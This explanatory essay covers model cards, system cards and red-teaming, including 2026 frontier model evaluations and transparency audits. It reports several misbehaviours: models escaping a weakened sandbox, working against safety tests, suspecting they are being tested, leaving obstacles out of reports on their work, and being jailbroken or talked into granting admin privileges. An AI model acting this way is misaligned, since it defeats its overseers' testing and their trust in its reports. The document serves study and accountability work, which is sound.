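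Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, compared model cards with ordinary documentation by asking 22 yes-or-no questions about 132 documents: 50 cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 README files on GitHub that didn't claim to be model cards. Only 32 percent covered out-of-scope uses, and 35 percent discussed ethics. Fewer than 10 percent gave any measurement to support the ethical discussion.

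The Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as the README files that weren't model cards. Company cards, and those that developers on GitHub had chosen to write, generally contained more. So the label "Model Card" on a website seems to have had little effect on what people wrote. The good cards probably came from developers who wanted to write one or whose employer required it.

A good card can be very specific. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images, lists conditions under which the model may fail, including objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20 percent hidden, and dim light. A customer who wants to put cameras in a car park can use this information.

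### Two experiments

Liang and colleagues tested whether adding model cards would increase downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of 100 words or fewer. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. They then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, using 92 similar models without new cards to control for site-wide changes.

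Liang and colleagues added 16 of the model cards in the week of 14 November 2022, and downloads of those models rose by 29 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.6 to 47.5 percent. Downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. But they had added cards to 26 other models a week earlier, and downloads of those rose by only 2.2 percent, against 2.4 percent in the comparison group. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect in this group. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads.

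Downloads are also an odd measure of a model card's success, because a good section on limitations should persuade some people to choose a different model. The result may interest developers who want an audience, but it can't show whether anyone used a model more carefully.

To help people write better model cards, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the card's sections beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links parts of the card to the code they describe, and warns the user about empty sections before export. To test it, they gave sixteen data scientists, half of them with DocML, a notebook and a poor model card. Participants had about 40 minutes to choose a model, build another one and update the card.

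Three of the eight participants in the DocML group added something on ethics, such as the model's use of race as a feature, and none of the eight without it did. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would still arise about 20 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). A technical problem kept one of the three from using DocML until nearly the end.

The tool didn't help people correct the card, either. Bhat and colleagues had planted three contradictions between the card and the code. The DocML group made nine corrections in total and the other group ten. But most people in the DocML group found it easier to get from the card to the relevant code, and those who used it kept the notebook and the card consistent more often. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't properly test whether reminders work, since they had just told both groups about model cards. It's also unknown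 whether a busy team would still pay attention to the reminders after six months.

### How much a card should cover

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, think the template is partly to blame for thin cards because it covers ethics only vaguely, near the end. They compiled 43 ethical requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation templates, three earlier studies and ten actual cards. The requirements include explaining how people can contest a harmful decision and how the developer checked the training data for bias.

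Mitchell and colleagues' template covers 20 of the 43 items. Five cards that earlier studies had praised together cover 13, and five cards for models then trending on Hugging Face together cover 11. All ten cards include some information on the quality of the data, training process or results. None covers how the model's outputs can be explained to users, and they contain almost nothing on fairness. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat the card as marketing.

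Ten cards is a small sample, and one researcher did most of the classification in each round. A card that met all 43 requirements would also be far longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, and some requirements make little sense for a small model trained at home. But lack of space is an unlikely explanation for the neglect of fairness, since model cards came out of research on unfair errors.

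### Why a card is only as reliable as its writer

Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones, at least in the near term. They recommended using cards alongside outside audits, adversarial testing and user feedback.

A developer can mislead readers without writing anything false. In the worked example, the developer could report only the 5.2 percent, test on a dataset with hardly any older people, or declare older people out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues' card describes the smile detector as intended particularly for younger audiences, and a less scrupulous developer could use a line like that to dismiss a bad result for older men.

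Bhat and colleagues quote a company that claimed to have tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of its model. But a model can often pick up race or sex from other information, and a developer who has no record of which groups people belong to can't check whether it did.

The audits can't catch this, because Bhat and colleagues checked whether information was present, not whether it was correct, and keyword searches can't judge correctness either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* gets closer because it tested the models themselves, and it found only a weak link between a complete card and good performance. A long card may be a sign of a conscientious developer, but the model still needs testing.

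Software can make cards complete more easily than it can make them informative. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) studied about 97,500 machine-readable records of the contents and origins of Hugging Face models. The records always included the required fields, but had little information on matters such as datasets, limitations and safety risks. Researchers have also started using language models to write the cards, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). This might save developers time, but someone still has to run the tests before a language model can summarise them.

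### Who acts on a model card

The numerical part of the original template covers unequal performance between groups. Developers can discuss deliberate misuse under its ethics questions, but the template doesn't call for any test of it. Safety concerns have since appeared in ordinary model cards. Chae and colleagues found words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the documentation of 256 of their 500 models, and words related to harmful bias in only 183. Mentioning a risk doesn't mean a developer tested for it, so these counts can't show that developers examine weapons risks more carefully than bias. They do suggest that developers now use model cards to address both communities' concerns.

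The developer's own staff normally write the card. Mitchell and colleagues put the developer's name in the opening section partly so that readers could spot conflicts of interest. Sometimes an outsider has to write it. Hugging Face's staff wrote the fuller card for GPT-2 on their site, and Bhat and colleagues found at least four other cards that the staff had written for models they hadn't made. An outside writer has less reason to exaggerate the model's strengths but usually has to rely on what its developer chose to publish.

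Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would have many kinds of reader, including engineers, regulators and people seeking a remedy for harm caused by a model, but in practice most cards are written for engineers. Of the 132 documents Bhat and colleagues examined, 45 linked to an academic paper for key information. Someone whose comment was wrongly hidden by a moderation system is unlikely to know which model was responsible, let alone read a paper about it.

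A bad result on a model card can lead to a repair, as the toxicity scorer's two versions suggest, though users had noticed the fault in version 1 before Mitchell and colleagues wrote the card. A list of out-of-scope uses doesn't bind anyone by itself. Chae and colleagues found acceptable-use policies for only 21.2 percent of the models they studied, and most of the models had permissive open-source licences that leave little legal room for such restrictions. They want developers to write a fuller "safety card" and back it with a licence that limits use. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more control because it can cut off customers who misuse it.

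## Writing and judging a system card

A model card describes one model, but most people use products that combine several models with ordinary software and human staff. Meta's blog post *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a document for whole systems. It gives the example of an image classifier that one product might use to find harmful posts and another might use to decide what to recommend. Users would learn little about either product from a card for the classifier alone.

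### Meta's system card for Instagram

Instagram's Equity team, which had already introduced model cards there, piloted the first system card. It covered feed ranking, which orders the unseen posts from accounts a user follows by how likely each post is to interest that user.

Procope, Cheema and colleagues describe the format in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*. The first page briefly describes the system, lists its authors and version, and shows a diagram of its components. From there a reader can open the model card for any of the models, or a summary of how well the other parts, such as human review, are working. The card can also show each step an actual input goes through in the system, and let the reader change the input to see how the result changes.

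Meta hoped that people with no technical background would understand the card as well as experts. It wanted to explain the principles of ranking without showing anyone how to get posts to the top, and without so much detail that attackers could reverse-engineer the system. Procope and colleagues suggested giving different readers different levels of access. They also expected cards to go out of date whenever engineers retrained or replaced a model. They left fairness and robustness for later work, so a reader of the original system card would learn how a product works but not much about how safe it is.

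### How OpenAI changed the meaning

OpenAI took up the term about two months later, in April 2022, when it published a system card for DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. The card focused on OpenAI's restrictions and on risks such as sexual images, stereotypes and disinformation. The GPT-4 system card followed in March 2023. In a footnote, OpenAI named model cards and system cards as its inspiration and cited Mitchell and colleagues' paper and Meta's work.

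The GPT-4 system card covers AI ethics topics, such as stereotypes and worse service for some groups of people, and AI safety topics, such as weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that a model might seek power. OpenAI kept Meta's idea of looking beyond the model by also describing its usage rules and monitoring. But Meta had written for people who wanted to know why a post appeared in their feed, while OpenAI was explaining what could go wrong with a system it was about to release. Anthropic now calls its own reports system cards too. Google called its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro a model card, though it serves much the same purpose.

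### From a test to a release

A current system card is easiest to understand by following one danger from the capability threshold to the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers dangers including biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers two models, Astra and the lighter Sol. The cyberattack results for Astra come from Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

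| Step | Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold considered | CB-2, the ability to help make novel weapons | Critical, the ability to attack many well-protected systems unaided |
| Test | A set of tests, with Claude Mythos 5.1 as the comparison | Exploiting recently published flaws in Chrome, and hunting for unknown flaws |
| Result | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses | Ran the attacker's code in 53.5 percent of attempts on Chrome |
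| Judgement | Below CB-2, but at CB-1, which concerns known weapons | At Critical |
| Safeguards | The same expanded safeguards as on Claude Fable 5.1 | Tighter default limits on risky requests |
| Decision | Release | Release |

OpenAI treats a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI groups GPT-6.2's tests by the threshold they inform and labels the rest "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results were supposed to count toward a threshold.

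OpenAI ran the Chrome test itself, on flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, the model it had released in September, succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts, and Sol in 50.5 percent. The security firm Irregular ran a separate evaluation, in which GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One of these flaws would let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. These results are a little inconsistent with a threshold about well-protected systems, so OpenAI probably either had stronger evidence from other tests or preferred to be cautious.

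A test result also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the ability. A model that refuses to plan an attack may still know how to do it, and someone may later get around the refusal. Anthropic therefore ran one test, a simulated covert influence campaign, on a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. It also tested the ordinary model as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer, without the extra safeguards that customers' requests pass through. In those tests Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but the result describes the model with only part of its protection.

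Developers can also give human experts a model and see what they achieve with it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of such an exercise from Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. One group of 16 people worked on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another group of 16 worked on rare earths. Thirteen people in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare earths group said they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was bad at telling new ideas from minor variations on old ones. The time savings are estimates, so they're weaker evidence than a comparison with people who did the same task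 unaided.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but he wants to know what score would have put it above. The same complaint is reasonable for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic cleared largely by comparing it with the previous model. If each new model is only modestly better than the last, a developer relying on such comparisons could pass a dangerous level without any system card showing a large jump.

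Safeguards hinder honest users too. OpenAI acknowledges that its new limits block some legitimate security research and make GPT-6.2 less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Anthropic responds to this problem by releasing some models in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

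### What happened to the nine sections

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nine sections before it covers preparedness, OpenAI's term for assessing a model against its capability thresholds. Those sections have little in common with the nine that made up the 2019 model card.

| Section of the 2019 model card | Closest heading in the first nine sections of the GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|
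| Model details | Model Data and Training |
| Intended use | Internal Deployment of Astra |
| Factors | Safe Completions for Users Under 18 |
| Metrics | None |
| Evaluation data | None |
| Training data | Model Data and Training |
| Quantitative analyses | Model Safety, Robustness, Health, Hallucinations, Alignment, Monitorability |
| Ethical considerations | None |
| Caveats and recommendations | None |

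A missing heading doesn't prove that the information is missing, because OpenAI can describe its metrics and test data beside each result. But the page counts show a change in emphasis. The section on data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7, while the alignment and monitorability sections run from page 20 to about page 70. Alignment is about whether the model does what its developers and users intend, and monitorability is about whether people can catch it when it doesn't, for example by reading its written reasoning. Neither has a counterpart in the 2019 template. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI moved the preparedness assessment close to the front.

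Model cards were invented mainly to report results for different groups of people, but readers now see almost none of those results. None of the headings in those nine sections mentions bias or fairness, and the only group of people they mention is users under 18. Anthropic did test Opus 5.5 for bias, and reports in its executive summary that results on its usage policy, user wellbeing, and "bias and integrity" were broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. A reader can't tell from this whether the model treats any group worse than another. Anthropic also reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts, but that result concerns opinions, not race, sex or age.

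Part of the explanation is technical. Like GPT-2, a chatbot has no single error rate to split by group, and its developer usually doesn't know the age or race of the people who use it. But developers could give the model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, much as the toxicity scorer's testers changed one word in each sentence, and publish the results for each group. Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain why tables of results by group are so much less prominent than tests for cyberattacks, which are also very difficult to design.

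System cards can change after publication. OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card twice in September 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the first change added results from updated alignment tests, and the second added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that use the model. A dated list of changes helps readers who check it, but someone who read the card only at release wouldn't have learned about dots.

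### Late cards, missing cards and agents without cards

People can judge a system card only after the developer publishes it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta, which had introduced system cards three years earlier, released its flagship Llama 4 model without a technical report.

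These cases come from a wider audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, risks and economic effects. The researchers asked each company to report on itself and compiled the information for the six that didn't. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

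The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators in 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But several companies they had scored before also lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. Some had clearly become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, when its overall score was still among the three highest.

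The gap is bigger for agents, which can browse the web, fill in forms or buy things for a user. Researchers led by Leon Staufer examined 30 prominent agents for the AI Agent Index, using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no third-party tests for 23. Browser agents were the worst documented, with 64 percent of their safety fields empty, compared with 43 percent for chat agents.

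Staufer complains that many developers document the underlying language model but say little or nothing about the agent they built on it. An agent can do harm through its tools, its memory or a malicious web page that hijacks it, and testing the model alone may not reveal this. Meta invented system cards to fill this same gap in model cards, but a document titled "system card" can still have it.

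### Tests that outsiders can't check

A published result is much more useful if an outsider can tell what it means. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how three developers reported their chemical and biological tests. It uses STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin, Righetti and others drew up with experts from governments, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, of which at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people requires different details from one graded by software.

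Three researchers scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of them first scored the report separately, and then all three settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test but only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. A developer that copied the best reporting from all three would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully.

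None of the companies gave an example question, fully explained how testers drew out the model's abilities, or said concretely what results would have changed the conclusion. The lack of example questions is a particular problem with private tests. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons from the consulting firm Deloitte, and a reader couldn't tell whether they tested knowledge of simple facts or the reasoning and planning that an attack would require.

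Small choices of method can hide progress. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only after the o3 report came out. Still, anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

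Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and might have equalled them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the virology experts had taken the harder version of their test. Readers still need to know about it, because a score above the experts' is much more worrying than a score slightly above the last Gemini's.

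Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues picked them for being unusually detailed, so other companies' reports were probably worse. They also think reporting has become more detailed over time, but later evidence suggests the problem hasn't gone away. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results because Anthropic had used its own testing software, a great deal of computing power or settings that its customers can't get. The other companies did much the same. Wan and colleagues add that none of the 13 companies they studied adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests, so readers can't rule out that a model had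 already seen some of the answers.

### How two audits disagreed about xAI

Auditing cards by hand takes a long time, a year in the case of the transparency index. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes a cheaper method, which scored documentation for 50 models for less than $3 in total. A program searched the web for each item on a list, and three language models labelled what it found as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The majority label decided the score. Safety tests and critical risks accounted for 45 of the 100 points.

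Most providers scored below 60 percent, while xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent. The 50 models together lost the most points on tests for deception, 148 of a possible 200. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety. The scorecard gives 3 points to fairness and bias, compared with 5 each to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

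xAI came near the top of the Atlas audit and at the bottom of the one by Wan and colleagues. The audits cover different things, since Wan and colleagues also ask about training data, computing power and effects on the economy. They finished scoring before October 2025, while the Atlas covers documentation for the newer Grok 4.1, in which xAI wrote a good deal about refusals and dual-use risks. But the three language models that did the Atlas scoring may also accept a confident paragraph that a human expert would question. They judged completeness and could not test whether the developer's statements were true. The Atlas paper is also a little careless, as it refers to 23 subsections but lists 36 in its table. Its method seems good enough to find missing sections, but much less useful for deciding which company to trust.

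The Atlas also illustrates why model cards are hard to compare. Its survey found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer usually decides which tests to run, whether a model has reached a threshold and how to describe the results, and it loses money if the results delay a release. Simula's researchers think this affected how Anthropic presented Mythos 5. The card includes a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its own behaviour. The safeguards also blocked fewer malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, and the model handled self-harm risks less well. Simula's researchers object that Anthropic reported these changes without emphasis, beneath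 a reassuring headline. They found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

"Seven times more likely" doesn't show how often the behaviour happened, and Anthropic did publish the finding. But few people read all of a long card, so a misleading headline can do nearly as much harm as an omission.

Simula's researchers also criticised Anthropic for a background safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without users being told. This is apparently the safeguard on developing frontier language models that Anthropic revised on 11 June 2026, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the revised card, Anthropic says the safeguard now passes the request to an Opus model and no longer differs in kind from Fable 5's other safeguards. The change seems to answer the complaint about secrecy. The other entries in Anthropic's list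 of changes are mostly small corrections, and none deals with reproducibility or the headline.

Anthropic's judgements about whether its models speed up AI research are harder to settle. For Opus 5.5, it looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI and found none. In November, it again decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz rejects this. A few days earlier, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned an unreleased model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2. METR's main estimate is just under a doubling, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic, but the upper end does and should have made Anthropic less confident.

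Developers sometimes report unflattering results in their own system cards. In its card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI disclosed that both models, Astra and Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi approves of OpenAI's plain reporting that the models had become easier to jailbreak, meaning users could more easily talk them out of their rules. OpenAI then adjusted what the models refuse. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for the ability to improve AI systems, when a lower rating would have been more convenient. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public.

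An honest developer with good tests can still get misleading results if the model recognises that it's being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep software from reaching anything outside it. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

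This may be a great improvement. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also the recent Claude models that most often expressed suspicion of being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. It also reviews records of its staff's use of the models, which should help because ordinary work looks less like a test.

### When secrecy is reasonable

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. The clearest case is the new software flaws that Irregular discovered, since publishing them before the software makers have fixed them would help criminals. An example question about biological weapons could name a dangerous pathogen. A description of how testers got the most out of a model could help attackers do the same, or help a competitor. Published test questions may also end up in the next model's training data and ruin the test.

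Reed and colleagues suggest ways around most of these problems. A developer can remove the pathogen's name from an example, or publish one question without giving away the whole test. It can also show the full method to an independent body, which then publicly confirms that the testers followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for this third-party confirmation when a developer leaves out a detail for security reasons.

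Security concerns can't explain everything the companies left out. Knowing the number of questions in a test wouldn't help a terrorist, nor would expert scores that other researchers have already published. The missing thresholds are a less clear case, because a developer may prefer to weigh all the evidence together when the science is immature and no single score settles the matter. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only that developers say in advance which results would suggest a substantially higher risk. This request seems modest, since companies could still change their minds if they explained why.

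*AI Transparency Atlas* gives other reasons: the cost of good documentation, the fear of helping competitors, the separation between engineering and safety teams, and the number of overlapping templates. IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose far more than its rivals do. But IBM and the two companies just below it in the index sell mainly to other businesses, which may be more likely to ask for disclosure. Five of the big frontier developers finished in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suspect that these developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

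### Who tests, who reads and who acts

System cards cover both communities' concerns, but not equally. OpenAI tracks three categories against its thresholds: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Bias isn't one of them, so even a very bad result on bias can't cross a threshold.

The developer's staff do much of the testing, with help from outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment, and the institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. These testers know a lot about catastrophic risks. No organisation that represents, say, job applicants or benefit claimants has an equally prominent place in the cards.

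Meta wanted Instagram users to read its system card, but hardly any of Anthropic's customers will finish the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most people who learn what is in a card hear it from journalists, bloggers or auditors, who choose what to pass on. A customer with a narrower question, such as whether a model is fit to assess tenants, may find that nobody has summarised the answer or even tested the model for that use.

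Crossing a threshold has consequences, though it usually doesn't stop a release. When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in September 2026, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly and encrypted its stored copies, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports, and then released it. Developers respond less predictably to results on other harms. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on requests about tracking and surveillance, which could matter a great deal to someone hiding from a violent partner. Anthropic reported the decline in its summary and released the model.

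## Running a red-team exercise

Much of the information in a system card about a model's failures comes from red-teaming. An exercise may involve a few experts for weeks or thousands of volunteers for a weekend. In a thorough exercise, the organisers choose a harm, recruit testers, decide how much access to give them, collect their attempts, score them, report the results, repair the system and test it again.

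### How the two communities handle each step

AI ethics researchers usually test for stereotypes, hate speech, misinformation or leaks of personal data. AI safety researchers more often test for help with weapons or cyberattacks, or for agents that take dangerous actions on their own. Testers' time is limited, so people disagree about which risks to prioritise. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, complain that a lot of red-teaming focuses more on "ungrounded, existential risks" than on tangible problems. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* argues more mildly that hypothetical worst cases shouldn't consistently overshadow harm that is already happening. In the safety researchers' defence, a developer can correct a stereotype after users complain but can't take back a working recipe for a pathogen, although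 the correction may not help someone who has already lost a job because of the stereotype.

People affected by a social harm are often good at recognising it, so ethics researchers tend to recruit them or open the exercise to the public. Safety researchers rely more on specialists, because a layperson can't tell whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work. According to Gillespie and colleagues, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts, mostly from cybersecurity and "trust and safety" (the field that deals with abuse on online platforms), to test GPT-4. Both communities also use language models to write attacks. DeepMind researchers did this in 2022 and found insulting remarks about groups of people and leaked personal data in the tested model's replies.

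The languages testers use also affect what they find. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a task in which testers had to get protected information out of a model. They needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to do it in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked at once. This is a single comparison, but an English-only exercise would have missed the problem.

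Testers may get access to the finished product, the model without its filters, or the model's internal workings. Safety researchers often want to test without the filters, because a criminal might steal the model or find a way around the filters. Ethics researchers have more reason to test the product that customers use, and outside testers often can't get access to anything else without the company's permission.

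Organisers need to record failed attempts as well as successful ones to calculate an attack success rate. They also have to decide what counts as one attempt, since a long conversation gives a model many chances to go wrong. For scoring, ethics researchers may ask members of the affected group whether a reply is offensive. Safety researchers prefer automated checks, such as whether an agent sent a file it wasn't supposed to, and ask specialists to judge the rest.

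A good report lets the developer reproduce the failure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also recommends a standard form for reports and a centre that passes them to other developers, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. The developer can then retrain the model, add a filter or remove a feature. A retest should include new attempts, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. It should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. Majumdar and colleagues consider an exercise without this follow-up merely performative.

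### Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large red-team exercises on language models. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each tester chatted in writing with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something bad. The instructions suggested topics but didn't define harm.

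After each turn, the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the model two chances to fail and gave Anthropic data for training safer models. At the end of the conversation, the tester rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and testers could finish at least ten conversations an hour.

Anthropic randomly assigned testers to one of 12 models without telling them which. The models came in three sizes and four types:

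- an ordinary language model
- the same model with examples of good behaviour in its instructions
- a version that wrote 16 replies and offered only the two least harmful
- a version that Anthropic had trained further on human feedback

The testers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35 percent of them successful. The examples of good behaviour made no clear difference, although they had seemed to help in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions. The version that discarded 14 of its 16 replies was the hardest to attack, but often because it was evasive.

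The best-known result is that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger. This result is less reliable than it sounds because it comes from an automatic harmlessness score, and Anthropic had trained those same models to score highly on it. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size.

People also disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attempts, their agreement was at most 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a level Ganguli and colleagues call poor to fair. Testers asked for instructions for making bombs and drugs, but the people involved may not have had the expertise to judge the answers. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, even though the models had learned some programming.

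Anthropic, a company concerned with AI safety, published the red-team attempts with a datasheet, a documentation format from AI ethics. The data covered the harms that concern each community. In the 1,000 attempts that reviewers labelled, the two most common subjects were discrimination and hate speech.

### DEF CON, 2023

In August 2023, the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas hosted a public red-team exercise on models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and the convention's AI Village as the organisers. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that 2,244 people produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics over two and a half days.

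Contestants picked challenges from a *Jeopardy!*-style board. KQED reported that false claims about a historical figure were worth 20 points and bias against a group of people was worth 50. Other challenges appear in the slides *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. In one, the contestant had to get a model to claim a qualification it didn't have, such as being a licensed therapist. In another, the model played a company's systems administrator and the contestant had to talk it into granting administrator privileges. The exercise therefore covered both social harms and computer security.

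ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that judges accepted 76 percent of the submissions for faulty maths, 61 percent for false geography and 45 percent for false legal information. The chatbots were much harder to trick into breaking their own rules.

These percentages are based on only 2,702 submissions from over 17,000 conversations, and contestants presumably mostly submitted the ones they thought had worked. So the exercise didn't show that a chatbot gets 76 percent of sums wrong, or even that three-quarters of the people who try to confuse it will succeed.

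Public red-teaming also had purposes besides measurement. Austin Carson of SeedAI told KQED that people from different backgrounds speak and reason differently, so they may find problems that a company's own staff would miss. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes public exercises as a valuable way to make people aware of how AI systems might fail and to put communities' own concerns first.

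### STAR, 2024

Anthropic let its testers choose what to attack. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave testers much more specific instructions. A program combined up to five settings, such as the rule to break, how aggressively to attack and what sort of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the program also chose a target group by race, gender or both.

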